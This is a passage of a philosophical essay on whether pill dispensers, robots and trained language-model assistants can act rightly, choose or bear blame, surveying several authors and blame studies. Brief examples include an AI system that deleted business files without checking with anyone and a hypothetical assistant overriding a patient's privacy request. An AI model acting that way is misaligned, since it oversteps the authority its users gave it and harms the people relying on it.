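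If a machine's behaviour can be neither morally good nor evil, there ought to be another way to assess it. Sison and Redín find one in Aristotle's distinction between production and action. *Production* (*poiesis*) creates something separate from the activity, such as a chair. *Action* (*praxis*), such as thinking or resting, has no such product. Excellence in production is a matter of technique. A chair is excellent if it meets an external standard that somebody could write down, and it matters little whether a carpenter or a machine made it. Excellence in action is virtue, which depends greatly on the manner and motive of the act. The purpose of making a chair is the chair itself, but Sison and Redín say the purpose of performing a generous act is to become a generous person.

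Machines belong with production, so the standard for judging them is technique. Moor classed the cash machine as an implicit ethical agent, but it is only reliable. Sison and Redín compare calling it ethical or honest to the mistake children make when they call a favourite cuddly toy "good". They add that we can ask whether a politician gives alms from kindness or only conforms to it outwardly, because he could do either. The question doesn't arise for a machine that can't depart from its program.

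This gives the correctness view the reason it lacked for thinking that no other kind of judgement fits the device, as step 5 of the argument requires. Sison and Redín write that a machine's proper functioning consists entirely in following rules, and that ethical judgement applies to the people who design, deploy and use it. But anyone who accepts their reason must stop applying "right", as well as "good choice", to a machine's actions. The inspector may say that the dispenser behaved correctly when it phoned the daughter, but if she says the call was wrong, she must be judging a person.

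The dispenser doesn't fit easily into the category of production, because it doesn't make anything. In Sison and Redín's example, a bed is an instrument of action, since people rest in it and resting doesn't produce a bed. A dispenser that helps a woman look after herself seems closer to the bed than to the carpenter's saw. That doesn't make the dispenser virtuous, since a bed isn't virtuous either. So technique is the appropriate standard because these things are instruments, whether or not they produce anything. The dispenser is obviously only an instrument, but people who hope to build an artificial moral agent dispute that this is true of every machine.

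For more advanced machines, Sison and Redín rely on the stronger claim that only living human beings have free will and understanding, because the soul makes them possible. They admit that the soul is "empirically unverifiable". A reader who doesn't believe in souls can still accept what they say about the dispenser, since it plainly has no wants or understanding.

### Lennie, Suzie and a stolen dog

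The simplest reply, from Conscious Entities, is that a good act doesn't need a good person. The post applies this even to acts done from "evil but confused motives", which describes the malicious neighbour. Welsh takes a similar view in his interview with Bartneck. He doesn't care whether it is a robot or a human that does right or wrong, and he expects that people will watch what a robot does and say it was the right thing.

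These replies are good arguments against the idea that a bad motive always makes an act wrong, but they don't show that an act can be right with no motive behind it. The neighbour meant to make her call, even though she was confused about what it would achieve.

People treat wrongness and blame as different things. In a study of how people judge humans and robots, Scheutz and Malle measured blame separately because it differs in important ways from judgements of what is wrong or permissible. They cite Williston's argument that someone caught in a moral dilemma may act wrongly without deserving blame. This supports separating wrongness from blame, but the person in the dilemma still has reasons for acting.

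In her Oxford doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) works out what an agent needs before its actions can be wrong. She distinguishes two kinds of moral agent. A *deontic moral agent* can do wrong ("deontic" means relating to duty, right and wrong). A *responsible moral agent* can also be accountable for the wrong it does, and so deserve blame. She thinks some deontic agents are not responsible.

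One of her examples is Lennie in John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men*, an adult with a severe cognitive impairment. He kills animals, and later a person, without meaning to, and he knows to some extent that he has done something wrong. Semler says that his actions are wrong but that he is not responsible for them. Another example is Suzie, a child who punches a classmate. We call the punch wrong, and an opponent might suggest that we say so only to teach her. Semler points out that we say it to one another when Suzie isn't listening. (In fact she doesn't exist, so nobody can be educating her.)

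Ordinary adults can temporarily be in the same position. If somebody coerces Kanav into stealing a coworker's dog, we may excuse him and still think that he wronged the coworker. Semler infers from such cases that there can be agents who are only ever capable of doing wrong without being responsible. Her opponent could object that Kanav's theft counts as wrong only because he is responsible in general, and the coercion only briefly lifts his responsibility. She replies that this would make a simpler capacity depend on a more sophisticated one, even when the agent doesn't use the more sophisticated one. That seems a fair answer, and the case of Suzie supports it independently.

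Semler agrees with the Andersons that wrongdoing doesn't require responsibility, but she thinks a deontic moral agent must still meet two conditions.

- It must be able to act intentionally, which requires mental states such as beliefs and desires. Ice on a pavement can injure somebody's back, but the ice has done nothing wrong.
- It must have moral concepts. A lion acts when it kills a gazelle, but the lion has no idea of wrongness, and we don't expect it to obey a rule against killing.

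An agent can follow the rules without meeting the second condition. Semler describes a toddler who shares his toys only so that other children will play with him, and who would hoard them if that brought more playtime. His behaviour conforms to morality but he has no grasp of it, so she doesn't count him as a deontic moral agent. To be responsible, an agent must also be able to adjust its behaviour to moral reasons and understand why its actions matter.

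The dispenser fails both basic conditions. The Andersons' reminder system looks more promising, since it stores numbers for harm and benefit and follows a principle about them, but its "harm" is probably only a label that the programmers understand. Semler takes from the philosophy of mind the idea that one sign of having a concept is being able to use it in new combinations. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute. The reminder system can score the harm of a missed dose but not the harm of a fall or a lie. Semler would therefore say that it behaves but doesn't act. She criticises Moor's classification for the same reason. His first three kinds of ethical agent may have no mental states, in which case none of them is a moral agent, however sophisticated its behaviour.

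Semler's weakest step is the requirement of mental states. The example of the ice shows that wrongdoing takes more than causing an injury, but not that only a mind could supply what is missing, because something that follows a moral principle without a mind differs from both ice and a person. Semler finds it implausible to call an action wrong if nothing mental lies behind it. Many people will share that intuition, though Floridi and Sanders, who were willing to call mindless systems evil, did not.

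### "Right" at one remove

Semler lets us say, loosely, that a machine did the wrong thing, and we can mean this in two ways. The first is that it behaved incorrectly, which means it didn't work as its designers intended, as when a robot vacuum cleaner fails to cross the room. The second is that its behaviour went against moral norms, as when the vacuum cleaner bumps into a child and hurts her. In the second case, we mean either that the result was bad or that the behaviour would have been wrong if a moral agent had done it.

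The last of these meanings lets an inspector say that the dispenser's call was wrong, in the sense that a person would have been wrong to make it, without implying anything about the dispenser's reasons. It also fits what ethicists do when they mark a program's answers against their own, since they are comparing those answers with what a person in that situation ought to do.

"Wrong if a person had done it" has no definite meaning until we specify what that person knows and what she has promised. The nurse would break the patient's confidence if she rang the daughter. A stranger who found the patient feverish and saw the daughter's number by the telephone would break no confidence, and would be right to ring. The dispenser has the nurse's job but knows less than the stranger. Even a precise comparison can mislead, because some things may be permissible for a person but not for a machine,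 as Ho argued about paternalism.

Someone who finds this too fragile can stop calling machines' actions "right" or "wrong" and call only their results "good" or "bad". Semler's own distinctions suggest this usage. She writes that we can compare two states of the world and say that one is better, but when we say that something is wrong we are judging an action. On this usage, the dispenser's call made the world better but was not a right action.

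A device has no duties, but people still may not use it to get better results by methods that are forbidden to them. Suppose the patient takes her tablets more regularly if a recorded voice tells her, falsely, that her doctor is watching. The dispenser has no duty not to lie, but the nurse does, and she would break that duty by switching on a machine that lies for her.

None of these authors discusses a pill dispenser, but their claims about machines in general indicate which judgements each would accept about the call to the daughter.

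| Position | Correct or incorrect behaviour | Right or wrong action | Good or bad choice | Good or bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Andersons | yes | only if it follows an ethical principle that it can cite | no | yes |
| Conscious Entities | yes | yes, as a "good act" or a bad one | no | yes |
| Parthemore and Whitby | yes | no, for lack of reasons | no | yes |
| Sison and Redín | yes, judged by technique | no, for lack of intention | no | yes, as usefulness or harm |
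| Semler | yes, as working or malfunctioning | only in a loose sense | no | yes |

They all refuse to call the dispenser's choice good or bad, and all can accept that its behaviour was correct. They disagree only about the second column of judgements. Some of this disagreement is about wording, since Sison and Redín can describe everything that happened to the patient without calling the dispenser's behaviour wrong. But whether a wrong took place also affects what the patient can demand afterwards.

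### What the patient can complain about

If a passer-by pushes a man over and breaks his arm, the man can demand an apology or compensation. Semler calls such claims part of a "moral toolkit" that comes with being wronged. If the wind had knocked him over, he would have nobody to be angry with. Likewise, a machine that isn't a moral agent can harm people but can't wrong them, so the people it harms can't use these tools against it.

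Her main example is an executive, Camilla, who has to dismiss one of two employees. It isn't obvious which, but there is a correct answer. The company lets her delegate the decision to her assistant manager or to an AI system. Semler assumes that both would decide reliably and supply good justifications. She still thinks that Camilla does wrong if she uses the system, because this replaces what should be a moral action with mere behaviour. If Fabiana, one of the employees, loses her job and believes that it was a mistake, she can accuse the assistant manager of treating her unjustly, but not the system.

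Semler argues that Fabiana is no better off for having been harmed but not wronged, because if nobody can violate her right to a fair decision, nobody can respect it either. She compares this with promises. We could avoid breaking promises by never making any, but we would lose what makes them worth having. It would be different if the whole firm collapsed and everyone lost their jobs, because then nobody would have been deciding about Fabiana.

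Another objection is that Fabiana can still complain about Camilla, who has wronged her. Semler accepts that Camilla is responsible for handing over the decision. But Fabiana's grievance is that she was the wrong person to dismiss, and Camilla did not choose whom to dismiss, so a complaint about Camilla would not address it. This is a real loss, though a company could reduce it by letting Fabiana appeal to a manager with the power to reverse the decision. If the manager rejected a sound appeal, that would be an action Fabiana could complain about directly.

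A machine that could do wrong without being responsible, as Lennie can, would raise a different problem. Semler imagines somebody putting a child in charge of distributing welfare benefits. If the child distributes them unfairly, that is wrong, but nobody is responsible for the unfair distribution, even though whoever appointed the child is responsible for the appointment. She contrasts this with a bank manager who makes a giraffe head of security. If the giraffe walks off with the money, the manager was foolish to appoint it, but the giraffe has done nothing wrong, so there is no wrong for which nobody is responsible. The dispenser is like the giraffe because it can't do wrong either.

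Semler's argument about Fabiana applies less strongly to pre-programmed devices than to the system in her example. Nobody had decided that Fabiana should go until the system produced its answer, whereas the dispenser's makers decided in advance when it should phone a relative, and the call followed their rule. If the rule was bad, the patient can complain to them about it. She can't complain that they decided to tell her daughter, because they had never heard of either woman. The nurse knew of both women and knew that the patient wanted privacy, but she didn't write the rule. The patient has a grievance against both the makers and the nurse, though none of them decided that morning to reveal her secret.

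## Whether being programmed rules out choosing (2009–2026)

The dispenser phones the daughter because its makers wrote a rule, but a critic can argue that genes and upbringing determine what the neighbour does just as much. Ruffo answered that people can at least partly escape such influences. That answer doesn't explain how people do this or why a machine couldn't.

### Four changes to the morning

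*Determinism* is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. If it is true, the facts of a hundred years ago already settled that the neighbour would ring.

*Incompatibilists* think that determinism would leave nobody free or morally responsible. If they are right and determinism is true, premise 2 holds, but only because nobody chooses anything. The neighbour would make no good or bad choices either, so the correctness view would no longer distinguish her from the dispenser.

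Other incompatibilists believe that people are free because determinism is false. But an undetermined action isn't necessarily a choice. The makers could fit the dispenser with a Geiger counter and have it phone the daughter only if the counter clicks within the next second. Nothing would determine beforehand whether it phoned, but it would be no closer to choosing. The philosopher Cogley, who wrote the essay on punishing robots in The Gradient, argues that it is an open question whether human wills are free in this demanding sense, so we shouldn't fault robots for failing to meet a standard that we may not meet either.

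*Compatibilists* think that a person can choose freely, and deserve praise or blame, even if determinism is true. Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, sums up the traditional version as the claim that we lack ultimate control but have enough control, or the right kind, to deserve blame for our wrongdoing. For John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, the right kind is "guidance control". Roughly, an agent has it when she acts from a process that is her own and responds to reasons. To test whether the process responds to reasons, we ask what she would do if the reasons were different. A man who washes his hands forty times a day, and wouldn't stop even if his kitchen caught fire, fails the test. Determinism doesn't prevent anyone from passing, because the test concerns different circumstances, which could cause the person to act differently.

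The neighbour and the dispenser both treat a heart tablet differently from a vitamin, so the dispenser responds to some difference between them. But suppose the neighbour knows about each of these changes.

| Change | Neighbour | Dispenser |
|---|---|---|
| The missed drug is a vitamin | doesn't ring | doesn't ring |
| The doctor stopped the heart tablets last night | doesn't ring | rings the daughter |
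| The daughter is in hospital herself | rings the doctor | rings the daughter |
| The patient has asked for privacy | hesitates | rings the daughter |

The neighbour does better partly because she has more information. If the makers connected the dispenser to the doctor's records and the daughter's calendar, it might pass the second and third rows. But if the pharmacist swapped the labels on the two drugs, it would phone about a missed vitamin. Telling it that vitamins can wait would make no difference unless somebody had written a rule for that. Fischer and Ravizza require an agent to recognise reasons, some of them moral, but the dispenser only reads a label.

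So the dispenser makes no choice on this account either, because it responds to too few reasons. Compatibilists don't object to programming as such. A written rule with fixed options will probably always fail to cover some cases, which gives premise 2 good practical support. But if a programmed device responded to moral reasons as widely as the neighbour does, a compatibilist would need a further argument to deny that it chose. That argument might come from the other half of guidance control, the requirement that the process be the agent's own.

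### The dean and the brainwashers

Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, observe that when critics argue that robots can't be responsible because they lack some capacity, such as consciousness or feeling, roboticists reply that they can build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore assume, for the sake of argument, that a robot has every capacity, and object to how it acquired them.

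They borrow a story from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who happily works twelve hours a day, seven days a week. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but values many other things more, for reasons she has thought about for years. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he hires brainwashers who secretly replace Beth's values with Ann's. Afterwards Beth loves the long hours and, on reflection, approves of them just as Ann does.

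1. Suppose that engineers give a robot everything that moral agency seems to require, including emotions and the ability to reflect on its values.
2. Ann and Beth now have the same values and the same powers of reflection, but only Ann is autonomous. So autonomy depends partly on how an agent got its values.
3. Beth's new values are *compelled*. She did not arrange to have them, and her own psychology prevents her from doing anything that would let her give them up.
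4. An agent can have compelled values even if it had no earlier ones. Mele imagines a devil who creates someone with unshakeable values already in place.
5. Engineers give a robot its basic goals, and it cannot give them up. This includes a robot that learns, because without some goal, such as a score to maximise, it would have no motive to learn or do anything else.
6. So the robot's basic goals are compelled, and this undermines its responsibility for actions that spring from them.

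Hakli and Mäkelä expect the reply that genes and upbringing determine people too. They answer that only some kinds of determination, such as the dean's, undermine autonomy. But they concede, following Mele, that compulsion need not come from an agent. That makes it hard to avoid concluding that people's autonomy is undermined too. People are born with a need for affection and an aversion to pain, long before they have any control over their mental lives, and as adults they may be unable to get rid of either.

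Suppose the neighbour has been kind since before she could do anything about it, and couldn't become cruel if she tried. By steps 3 and 4 her kindness is compelled, yet most of us would praise her for ringing. Gogoshin cites the philosopher Susan Wolf's argument that someone incapable of cruelty still deserves praise for acting well. If Wolf is right, having values that one didn't choose and can't give up doesn't always undermine responsibility.

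Beth's case may seem so clear because she had worked out how she wanted to live, and the dean had that erased. A new robot has lost nothing, and neither has the devil's creature, whose case is much less clear.

Hakli and Mäkelä could point out that people can at least revise their values. They describe a boy who adopts the outlook of his tyrannical father, a soldier, and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years he begins to doubt what he is doing and ends up a peace activist. But step 1 gave the robot the same ability to examine its values and adopt better ones. If the goals in step 5 stop it from using that ability, step 1 granted less than it seemed to. Otherwise, the robot could revise its values as the mercenary did.

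The story also shows that "reasons of its own" is ambiguous. Beth goes to the office because she loves philosophy, but the way she came to love it makes that reason hard to call her own. The dispenser has no reasons at all, so the dean's case isn't needed to show that it makes no choices. The case matters only for a far more capable machine that does have reasons, and for that machine the comparison with people is a serious problem.

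### The friend who stayed in the bar

Gogoshin reaches the opposite conclusion by requiring less of any responsible agent, human or machine. Gogoshin starts from an idea inspired by P. F. Strawson's essay *Freedom and Resentment*, that a responsible agent is a fitting target of reactions such as resentment and gratitude. Gogoshin argues that in practice we react mostly to behaviour, because we cannot see other people's motives. We rarely ask people who behave well why they did it, so a man who helps a colleague only to impress bystanders gets the same thanks as anyone else. We do ask wrongdoers, but they often invent their reasons afterwards.

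On this account blame works largely as training, and in this respect, Gogoshin writes, "we are programming one another". Gogoshin imagines someone who has promised to help a friend move house but stays in a sports bar to see the end of a match. The friend's resentment hurts him, so he may well turn up next time. He may have understood why promises matter, or he may want to avoid being resented again. His friend will find it hard to tell which, but gets the help in either case.

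Gogoshin concludes that an agent is morally responsible if it has the capacity to behave reliably according to moral norms. A robot with that capacity would therefore be responsible and belong to the moral community. Gogoshin leaves it to others to say whether anyone can build such a robot.

Most of this is compatible with the correctness view, although it sounds like a refutation. Gogoshin reserves a higher level, moral autonomy, for agents who act for moral reasons, and does not think that these robots reach it. A good choice depends on the chooser's reasons, so the robots do not make good choices. They get credit for reliably meeting a standard, which in this case is morality. A defender of the correctness view who takes morality as the standard can accept all of this except the word "responsible". Even that word has a different meaning here, because Gogoshin allows that it might never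 be appropriate to blame a responsible robot.

Gogoshin's claim about people is a greater threat to the correctness view. If we also judge one another mostly by behaviour, the contrast between people and machines is smaller than that view implies. But we may still be judging motives even though they are hard to see. A doctor who can't see an infection has to go by the patient's temperature, but she is treating the infection. And when we do learn a motive, as with the malicious neighbour, it changes our judgement.

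### A complaint button

Cogley wants a responsible robot to do more than behave reliably. It must also respond to blame. He argues that human guilt is partly a way of correcting errors, because other people's criticism leads us to see a situation differently next time. A machine could have a state that does the same work without any unpleasant feeling. He calls this "machine guilt", and it has three parts:

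- a way to represent having done the wrong thing within some area of activity;
- a way to represent how serious the wrong was;
- a mechanism by which these representations change how the machine rates its possible actions.

Cogley thinks that a robot with machine guilt would deserve blame when it acted wrongly. Blame would appropriately mark the robot's action as wrong. Blame also serves to get the wrongdoer to admit the fault, which the robot could do by reporting that it was changing its representations. Cogley also defends treating the robot as we treat people when we punish them, such as by disabling it to express condemnation, though he accepts that this isn't strictly punishment if nothing can hurt the robot.

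Suppose the makers of the dispenser add a button marked "You shouldn't have done that". The patient can press it up to five times, depending on how upset she is. The dispenser adds the presses to a total for whatever it did last, and once the total for phoning the daughter passes ten, it stops phoning her. This seems to be a simple form of machine guilt, though a grandson who pressed the button for fun would have the same effect, and the dispenser couldn't object that his complaint was unfair. If the patient complained to the neighbour, the neighbour might apologise, or say she would do it again because the patient could have died.

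Cogley could answer that his robots respond to criticism from relevant people, who don't include the grandson, and that they are already sensitive to moral considerations in their own field. A military robot, for example, would have to recognise when soldiers are surrendering. But then his answer depends mainly on this sensitivity, which machine guilt only improves. Cogley also has in mind robots that learn, so he doesn't dispute premise 2 as it applies to the dispenser.

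Cogley does have a good argument against judging every machine by an engineering standard. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller treat an autonomous weapon like any other engineered product. They say an army may use it if it puts non-combatants at less risk than human soldiers would, and if the risk is as low as technology allows. Nobody is to blame if a bridge properly designed for the worst rain in 500 years collapses in the worst rain in 1,000. Cogley asks us to imagine a battalion trained so rigorously that its soldiers meet the same two conditions. If one of them commits a war crime, the battalion's low risk doesn't settle whether she deserves blame.

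This is convincing about the soldier because, as Cogley says, she decides whether to stay within the aims of the mission. He thinks the weapons Simpson and Müller discuss, such as one that attacks only pickup trucks with heavy guns mounted on the back, don't have that kind of autonomy. His argument leaves the engineering standard in place for those weapons and for the dispenser.

### The nurse's work and the nurse's role

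Gogoshin counts robots as responsible if they can meet the expectations that go with a social role. In *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, Seumas Miller (2025; not the Miller who wrote with Johnson about the door) doubts that robots can hold most such roles. He distinguishes organisational roles from institutional ones. An organisational role consists of tasks that serve a shared goal. Two robots might fill such a role if they lifted a piano onto a truck, each adjusting to the other, and did this kind of work every day. An institutional role, such as a teacher's or a police officer's, also carries rights and duties, many of them moral.

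Miller sees two obstacles for robots. The first is that people choose a robot's ultimate goals, and the robot selects only the means. On its own, this would exclude too many people, since a newly qualified nurse didn't choose her hospital's goals. Miller argues that the members of an institution must keep working out what a goal requires, as American leaders did in 1945 when they decided what it would take to win the war. But many jobs leave little room for that.

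His second, more persuasive obstacle is that a robot can't recognise moral rights and duties or act for their sake. Miller applies Kant's distinction to argue that a robot can conform with a rule against killing but can't act from a duty not to kill.

The dispenser does some of a nurse's work, but the nurse also has a duty to keep the patient's secrets, and her manager has authority over her. The manager can ask her to justify a telephone call, and she can give a good or a bad answer. The manager can reset the dispenser, which Miller calls causal control, but can't expect a justification from it. Miller concludes that only the operators, designers and owners of robots are accountable for what robots do.

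Miller argues that engineers can't reliably get round this by turning duties into rules that a machine can follow. For example, they might replace the rule against killing the innocent with a rule that a military robot must not fire at anyone without a weapon or a certain uniform. But spies and terrorists dress like everyone else. He adds that moral principles depend on one another. Whether soldiers may put civilians at risk depends on whether the attack is necessary, so a precise rule about civilians can't stand alone. The dispenser's "urgent" label is a substitute of the same kind, and it works as long as the pharmacist is careful.

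Miller limits his argument to existing robots, so it can't show that no machine could ever hold an institutional role. But it does show, against Gogoshin, that whether a robot can hold a role depends on what the role involves. A robot may reliably do what the role requires, but it can't answer for how it does it. Gogoshin sees this gap and proposes "alternative accountability structures", meaning institutions that would take responsibility on behalf of those who can't. In practice this comes close to Miller's conclusion, since people would again answer for what the robot does.

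### A robot called Jarvis

One defence of the correctness view is that people don't blame simple machines such as toasters. Psychologists have tested whether this attitude extends to robots. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) compared judgements of a person and a robot who could sacrifice one life to save several, using two online experiments with 316 participants.

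Participants expected the robot to make the sacrifice more than they expected the person to, and they blamed the robot more if it didn't. They blamed the person more for making the sacrifice than for doing nothing, even though they generally thought it permissible for a person to make it. Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, report three further studies in which people blamed robots more for failing to act and humans more for acting.

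*Innocence over utilitarianism*, which reports eight experiments with 3,752 participants, suggests that people do not simply want a machine to save the most lives. In a rescue scenario where doing nothing was not an option, participants judged a robot more favourably when it rescued one innocent victim of an accident than when it rescued two people who were to blame for it.

There is also a dispute about whether people care what a machine intends or knows. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes more than 80 randomised experiments from which researchers concluded that people judge machines by outcomes and humans more by intentions. If they are right, the public already treats machines as a separate case, but judges them by results, whereas the correctness view would judge them against a specification.

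Stuart and Kneer (2021) found something different in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, in which 513 participants in the United States each read one of twelve versions of a story. Jarvis manages the potato fields of a farming company and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot with artificial intelligence, and either knows about the pollution or doesn't. Either a dry season leaves many people seriously ill, or a wet season dilutes the fertiliser and nobody suffers. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved.

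Whether Jarvis was a person, a company or a robot made no significant overall difference to how wrong people thought the action was. His knowledge had a large effect, about ten times that of the harm on the researchers' measure of effect size, and there was no sign that it mattered less for the robot. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results and reports that blame was also relatively similar for all three, although Stuart and Kneer had expected participants to blame the person most and the robot least.

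These results are awkward for Gogoshin and for anyone who relies on public agreement with the correctness view. Jarvis spreads the same fertiliser on the same field in every version, so if people judged only behaviour, one sentence about what he knew should have made little difference to their judgements. Gogoshin could reply that in real life, unlike in a story, we usually have to guess what someone knows.

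The experiment has two limitations as evidence about premise 2. First, the story says the robot "can take his own decisions", which the correctness view denies of programmed devices. Second, the lowest point on the blame scale means "no blame at all", so someone who thinks the question doesn't apply to a robot would have to give the same answer as someone who thinks the robot had a perfect excuse.

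Stuart and Kneer acknowledge that people who blame machines may be mistaken. Cogley describes an experiment by Kahn and colleagues that shows how this can happen. Participants hunted for objects in a game judged by a robot called Robovie. However many they found, Robovie insisted they had found only five, and many of them argued with it. Afterwards, 65 percent held Robovie accountable to some degree, while none held a vending machine accountable. Most believed Robovie was operating on its own, but the experimenters were controlling it from out of sight.

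A survey can undermine an argument that appeals to what everyone thinks, but it can't refute a conceptual claim like premise 2. The vending machine example suggests that everyone does agree about simple devices. Surveys can also show how people assign blame when they are told that a machine can't bear it, which matters for an objection about the effects of judging machines in terms of correctness.

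### Where the machine's share goes

The objection is that calling a machine's behaviour correct hides the choices of the people who designed it. When a company announces that its dispenser worked correctly, this sounds like a judgement of everything that happened, so a listener may not think to ask who decided that the machine should phone relatives or why it had no privacy setting.

A defender can reply that judging a machine's behaviour as correct or incorrect draws attention to its designers, because behaviour is correct only by some standard and we can ask who set it. On this view, if the machine can't deserve blame, any blame must belong to people, and blaming the machine excuses them. Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people read about real AI failures that involved a moral violation. Those readers attributed more wrongness to the AI, but not to the organisation,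 programmers or users behind it.

Nguyen and colleagues' own experiment tests part of this reply. They asked 199 people in the United States to each act as a juror in two of four cases in which generative AI had played a part in some harm. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the system, the person who used it and the system itself. About 36 percent gave the system some of the fault in at least one case. How much fault jurors gave the system had little to do with whether they thought everyday AI had feelings or self-control. One juror, judging a case of lost business data, gave the system 65 percent of the fault because it had deleted files without checking with anyone, and saw no reason to blame the company separately.

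The researchers then explained that the system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked the jurors to divide the fault again. If the defender's reply is right, the jurors should have given most of the system's share to the company. That didn't happen, for example, with three jurors who had started with identical figures in a case about a leaked manuscript.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
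|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First juror afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second juror afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third juror afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first juror gave all of the system's share to the company. The second increased everyone's share proportionally. The third moved the system's share, and some of the company's, to the victim and the user. Of the 97 answers that had blamed the system, 71 moved at least part of its share to the victim or the user. If we don't count proportional increases like the second juror's, the figure is 26 out of 95.

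The systems in these cases were not pre-programmed devices, and a company that deploys a system may not have designed it. Nguyen and colleagues don't insist that the company should bear the whole share. But the jurors' answers suggest that telling people not to blame the machine won't by itself make them think of whoever built or deployed it. Some will blame whoever was nearest, such as the nurse or even the patient in the dispenser case.

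Courts can deal with this through a legal rule. When an employee causes harm at work, the employer is generally liable for the employee's share. In a Pennsylvania case, the jury assigned 19 percent of the fault to an employee and 45 percent to the employer, and the court added the two together. If courts treated a machine's share the same way, the company would have to pay it, whatever the jurors felt about the machine.

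The defender's reply also works better for decisions that the makers wrote down. An inspector with the specification can ask who chose the half-hour wait, and why. But nobody wrote anything about the patient's privacy, so even if she checked every line, she would have to talk to the patient to learn that something was missing.

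## Systems that are trained rather than programmed (2004–2026)

An inspector can read the pill dispenser's program to find out why it telephoned the daughter. If a language model had made the call, she would find no line of code for it. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and companies now connect such models to telephones, calendars and other software so that they can act as assistants. Nobody writes out the models' options in advance, so premise 2, the claim about pre-programmed devices, doesn't obviously apply to them.

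### An assistant in the patient's kitchen

Suppose the nurse replaces the dispenser with an assistant built on a language model. It can talk to the patient, detect whether the drawer is open and make telephone calls. The nurse's only instruction is to make sure the patient takes her tablets and to get help if she may be in danger. On Tuesday the heart tablet is still in the drawer at nine. The patient has told the assistant that she doesn't want her daughter to hear about her illness. The assistant might ring the daughter anyway, ring the doctor, or ask the patient how she feels. It might also ring the daughter and suggest she drop in for coffee, without mentioning the tablets. The dispenser could not have made that last call, because nobody had put it on the list.

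The assistant's developers still decided a great deal. In outline, they train a system like this as follows.

1. They choose the design of a network and a huge collection of text. The network contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out more or less random.
2. The network receives part of a passage and gives a probability to every word that might come next. If the next word is "phoned" and the network gave it a probability of 0.2, the usual measure of error is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. The training program then changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. If the probability rises to 0.25, the error falls to about 1.39. The program repeats this for an enormous number of passages.
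3. The developers collect responses to sample requests, and people or other models judge which responses are better. Further training makes responses like the preferred ones more likely.
4. The developers release the system. In most products the weights then stay as they are while people use it.

So people chose the data, the feedback and the targets, which are the quantities that training is meant to improve. They did not set the weights individually or decide what the system should do about a missed heart tablet and a request for privacy.

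### Two meanings of "pre-programmed"

In the narrow sense used in premise 2, a device is pre-programmed if people listed its options and wrote the rule for selecting among them. One could still call the assistant pre-programmed in a wider sense, because its developers shaped its dispositions, meaning its tendencies to behave in one way rather than another.

| | Did people write out the options and the rule? | Did other people shape the dispositions? |
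|---|---|---|
| Dispenser | yes | yes |
| Language-model assistant | no | yes, through data, feedback and targets |
| Neighbour | no | yes, through her upbringing |

A language model picks each word from a fixed vocabulary, by a calculation that is also fixed once training ends, as a defender of the narrow sense might point out. But a fixed vocabulary doesn't mean that the model's makers listed its options, just as a keyboard's manufacturer doesn't list a novelist's options by fixing the keys. The calculation is a rule of sorts, but no person formulated it or decided that it was a good rule for patients with heart disease, whereas the dispenser's makers did decide that a missed heart tablet called for a telephone call.

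The wide sense applies to the assistant, and Welsh uses it when he says that whoever chose a robot's training data holds the strings. But it supports the correctness view much less, because it also applies to the neighbour, so the objection about upbringing arises again.

Extending premise 2 to the assistant therefore requires an argument about what the assistant is like now. One possible argument is that the assistant, like the dispenser, responds to too few reasons. But if somebody tells it that the doctor stopped the tablets last night, it may well decide not to call, although nobody wrote a rule for this. The other is Sharkey's argument that nothing matters to a machine. This doesn't depend on how the machine got its dispositions, so it applies to trained machines as well as programmed ones, but it was always harder to prove.

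### The lift that learned

Training also makes it harder to decide whom to blame. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) was the first well-known statement of this difficulty. Matthias begins with how we usually assign responsibility for machines. The operator is responsible for the results as long as the machine works as its manufacturer specified, because she can learn from the manual what it will do and so has control over it. If the machine departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible instead. For example, someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

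This arrangement depends on someone being able to say what the machine should do in each situation. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that learns the building's traffic by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The operator gave no command that caused the delay. The manufacturer could not have predicted it, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control over the lift to deserve blame for the delay, and he calls this a responsibility gap.

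He attributes the gap to two features of learning machines. A neural network has no list of what it has learned, so its makers can find out only by testing it. And a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so its makers must permit them. When the lift left the executive waiting, it may have been exploring exactly as its algorithm required, and so behaving correctly by the algorithm's standard but not by the standard of anyone waiting for a lift.

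The gap seems narrower than Matthias suggests. Anybody could have known that a lift that experiments would sometimes strand someone, even if nobody could have known that it would strand this executive on this morning. An engineer could have limited every wait to five minutes. In a footnote, Matthias accepts that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but he treats this as a separate matter, while the executive might consider it the main one. We hold people responsible for keeping a dangerous dog even if they couldn't have predicted whom it would bite.

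In the remaining cases, the makers took every reasonable precaution and the harm was of a kind that nobody foresaw. Matthias observes that society already has ways to deal with accidents that are nobody's fault, such as sharing the cost through taxes and insurance. The gap also does not mean that the machine takes over the blame. Matthias attributes the lift's error to the lift, but he says the gap concerns the human side of the relationship.

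If the kitchen assistant's weights stay fixed after release, it differs from the lift because its developers can test the same network the patient will use. They still can't test every conversation she might have with it.

### OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution

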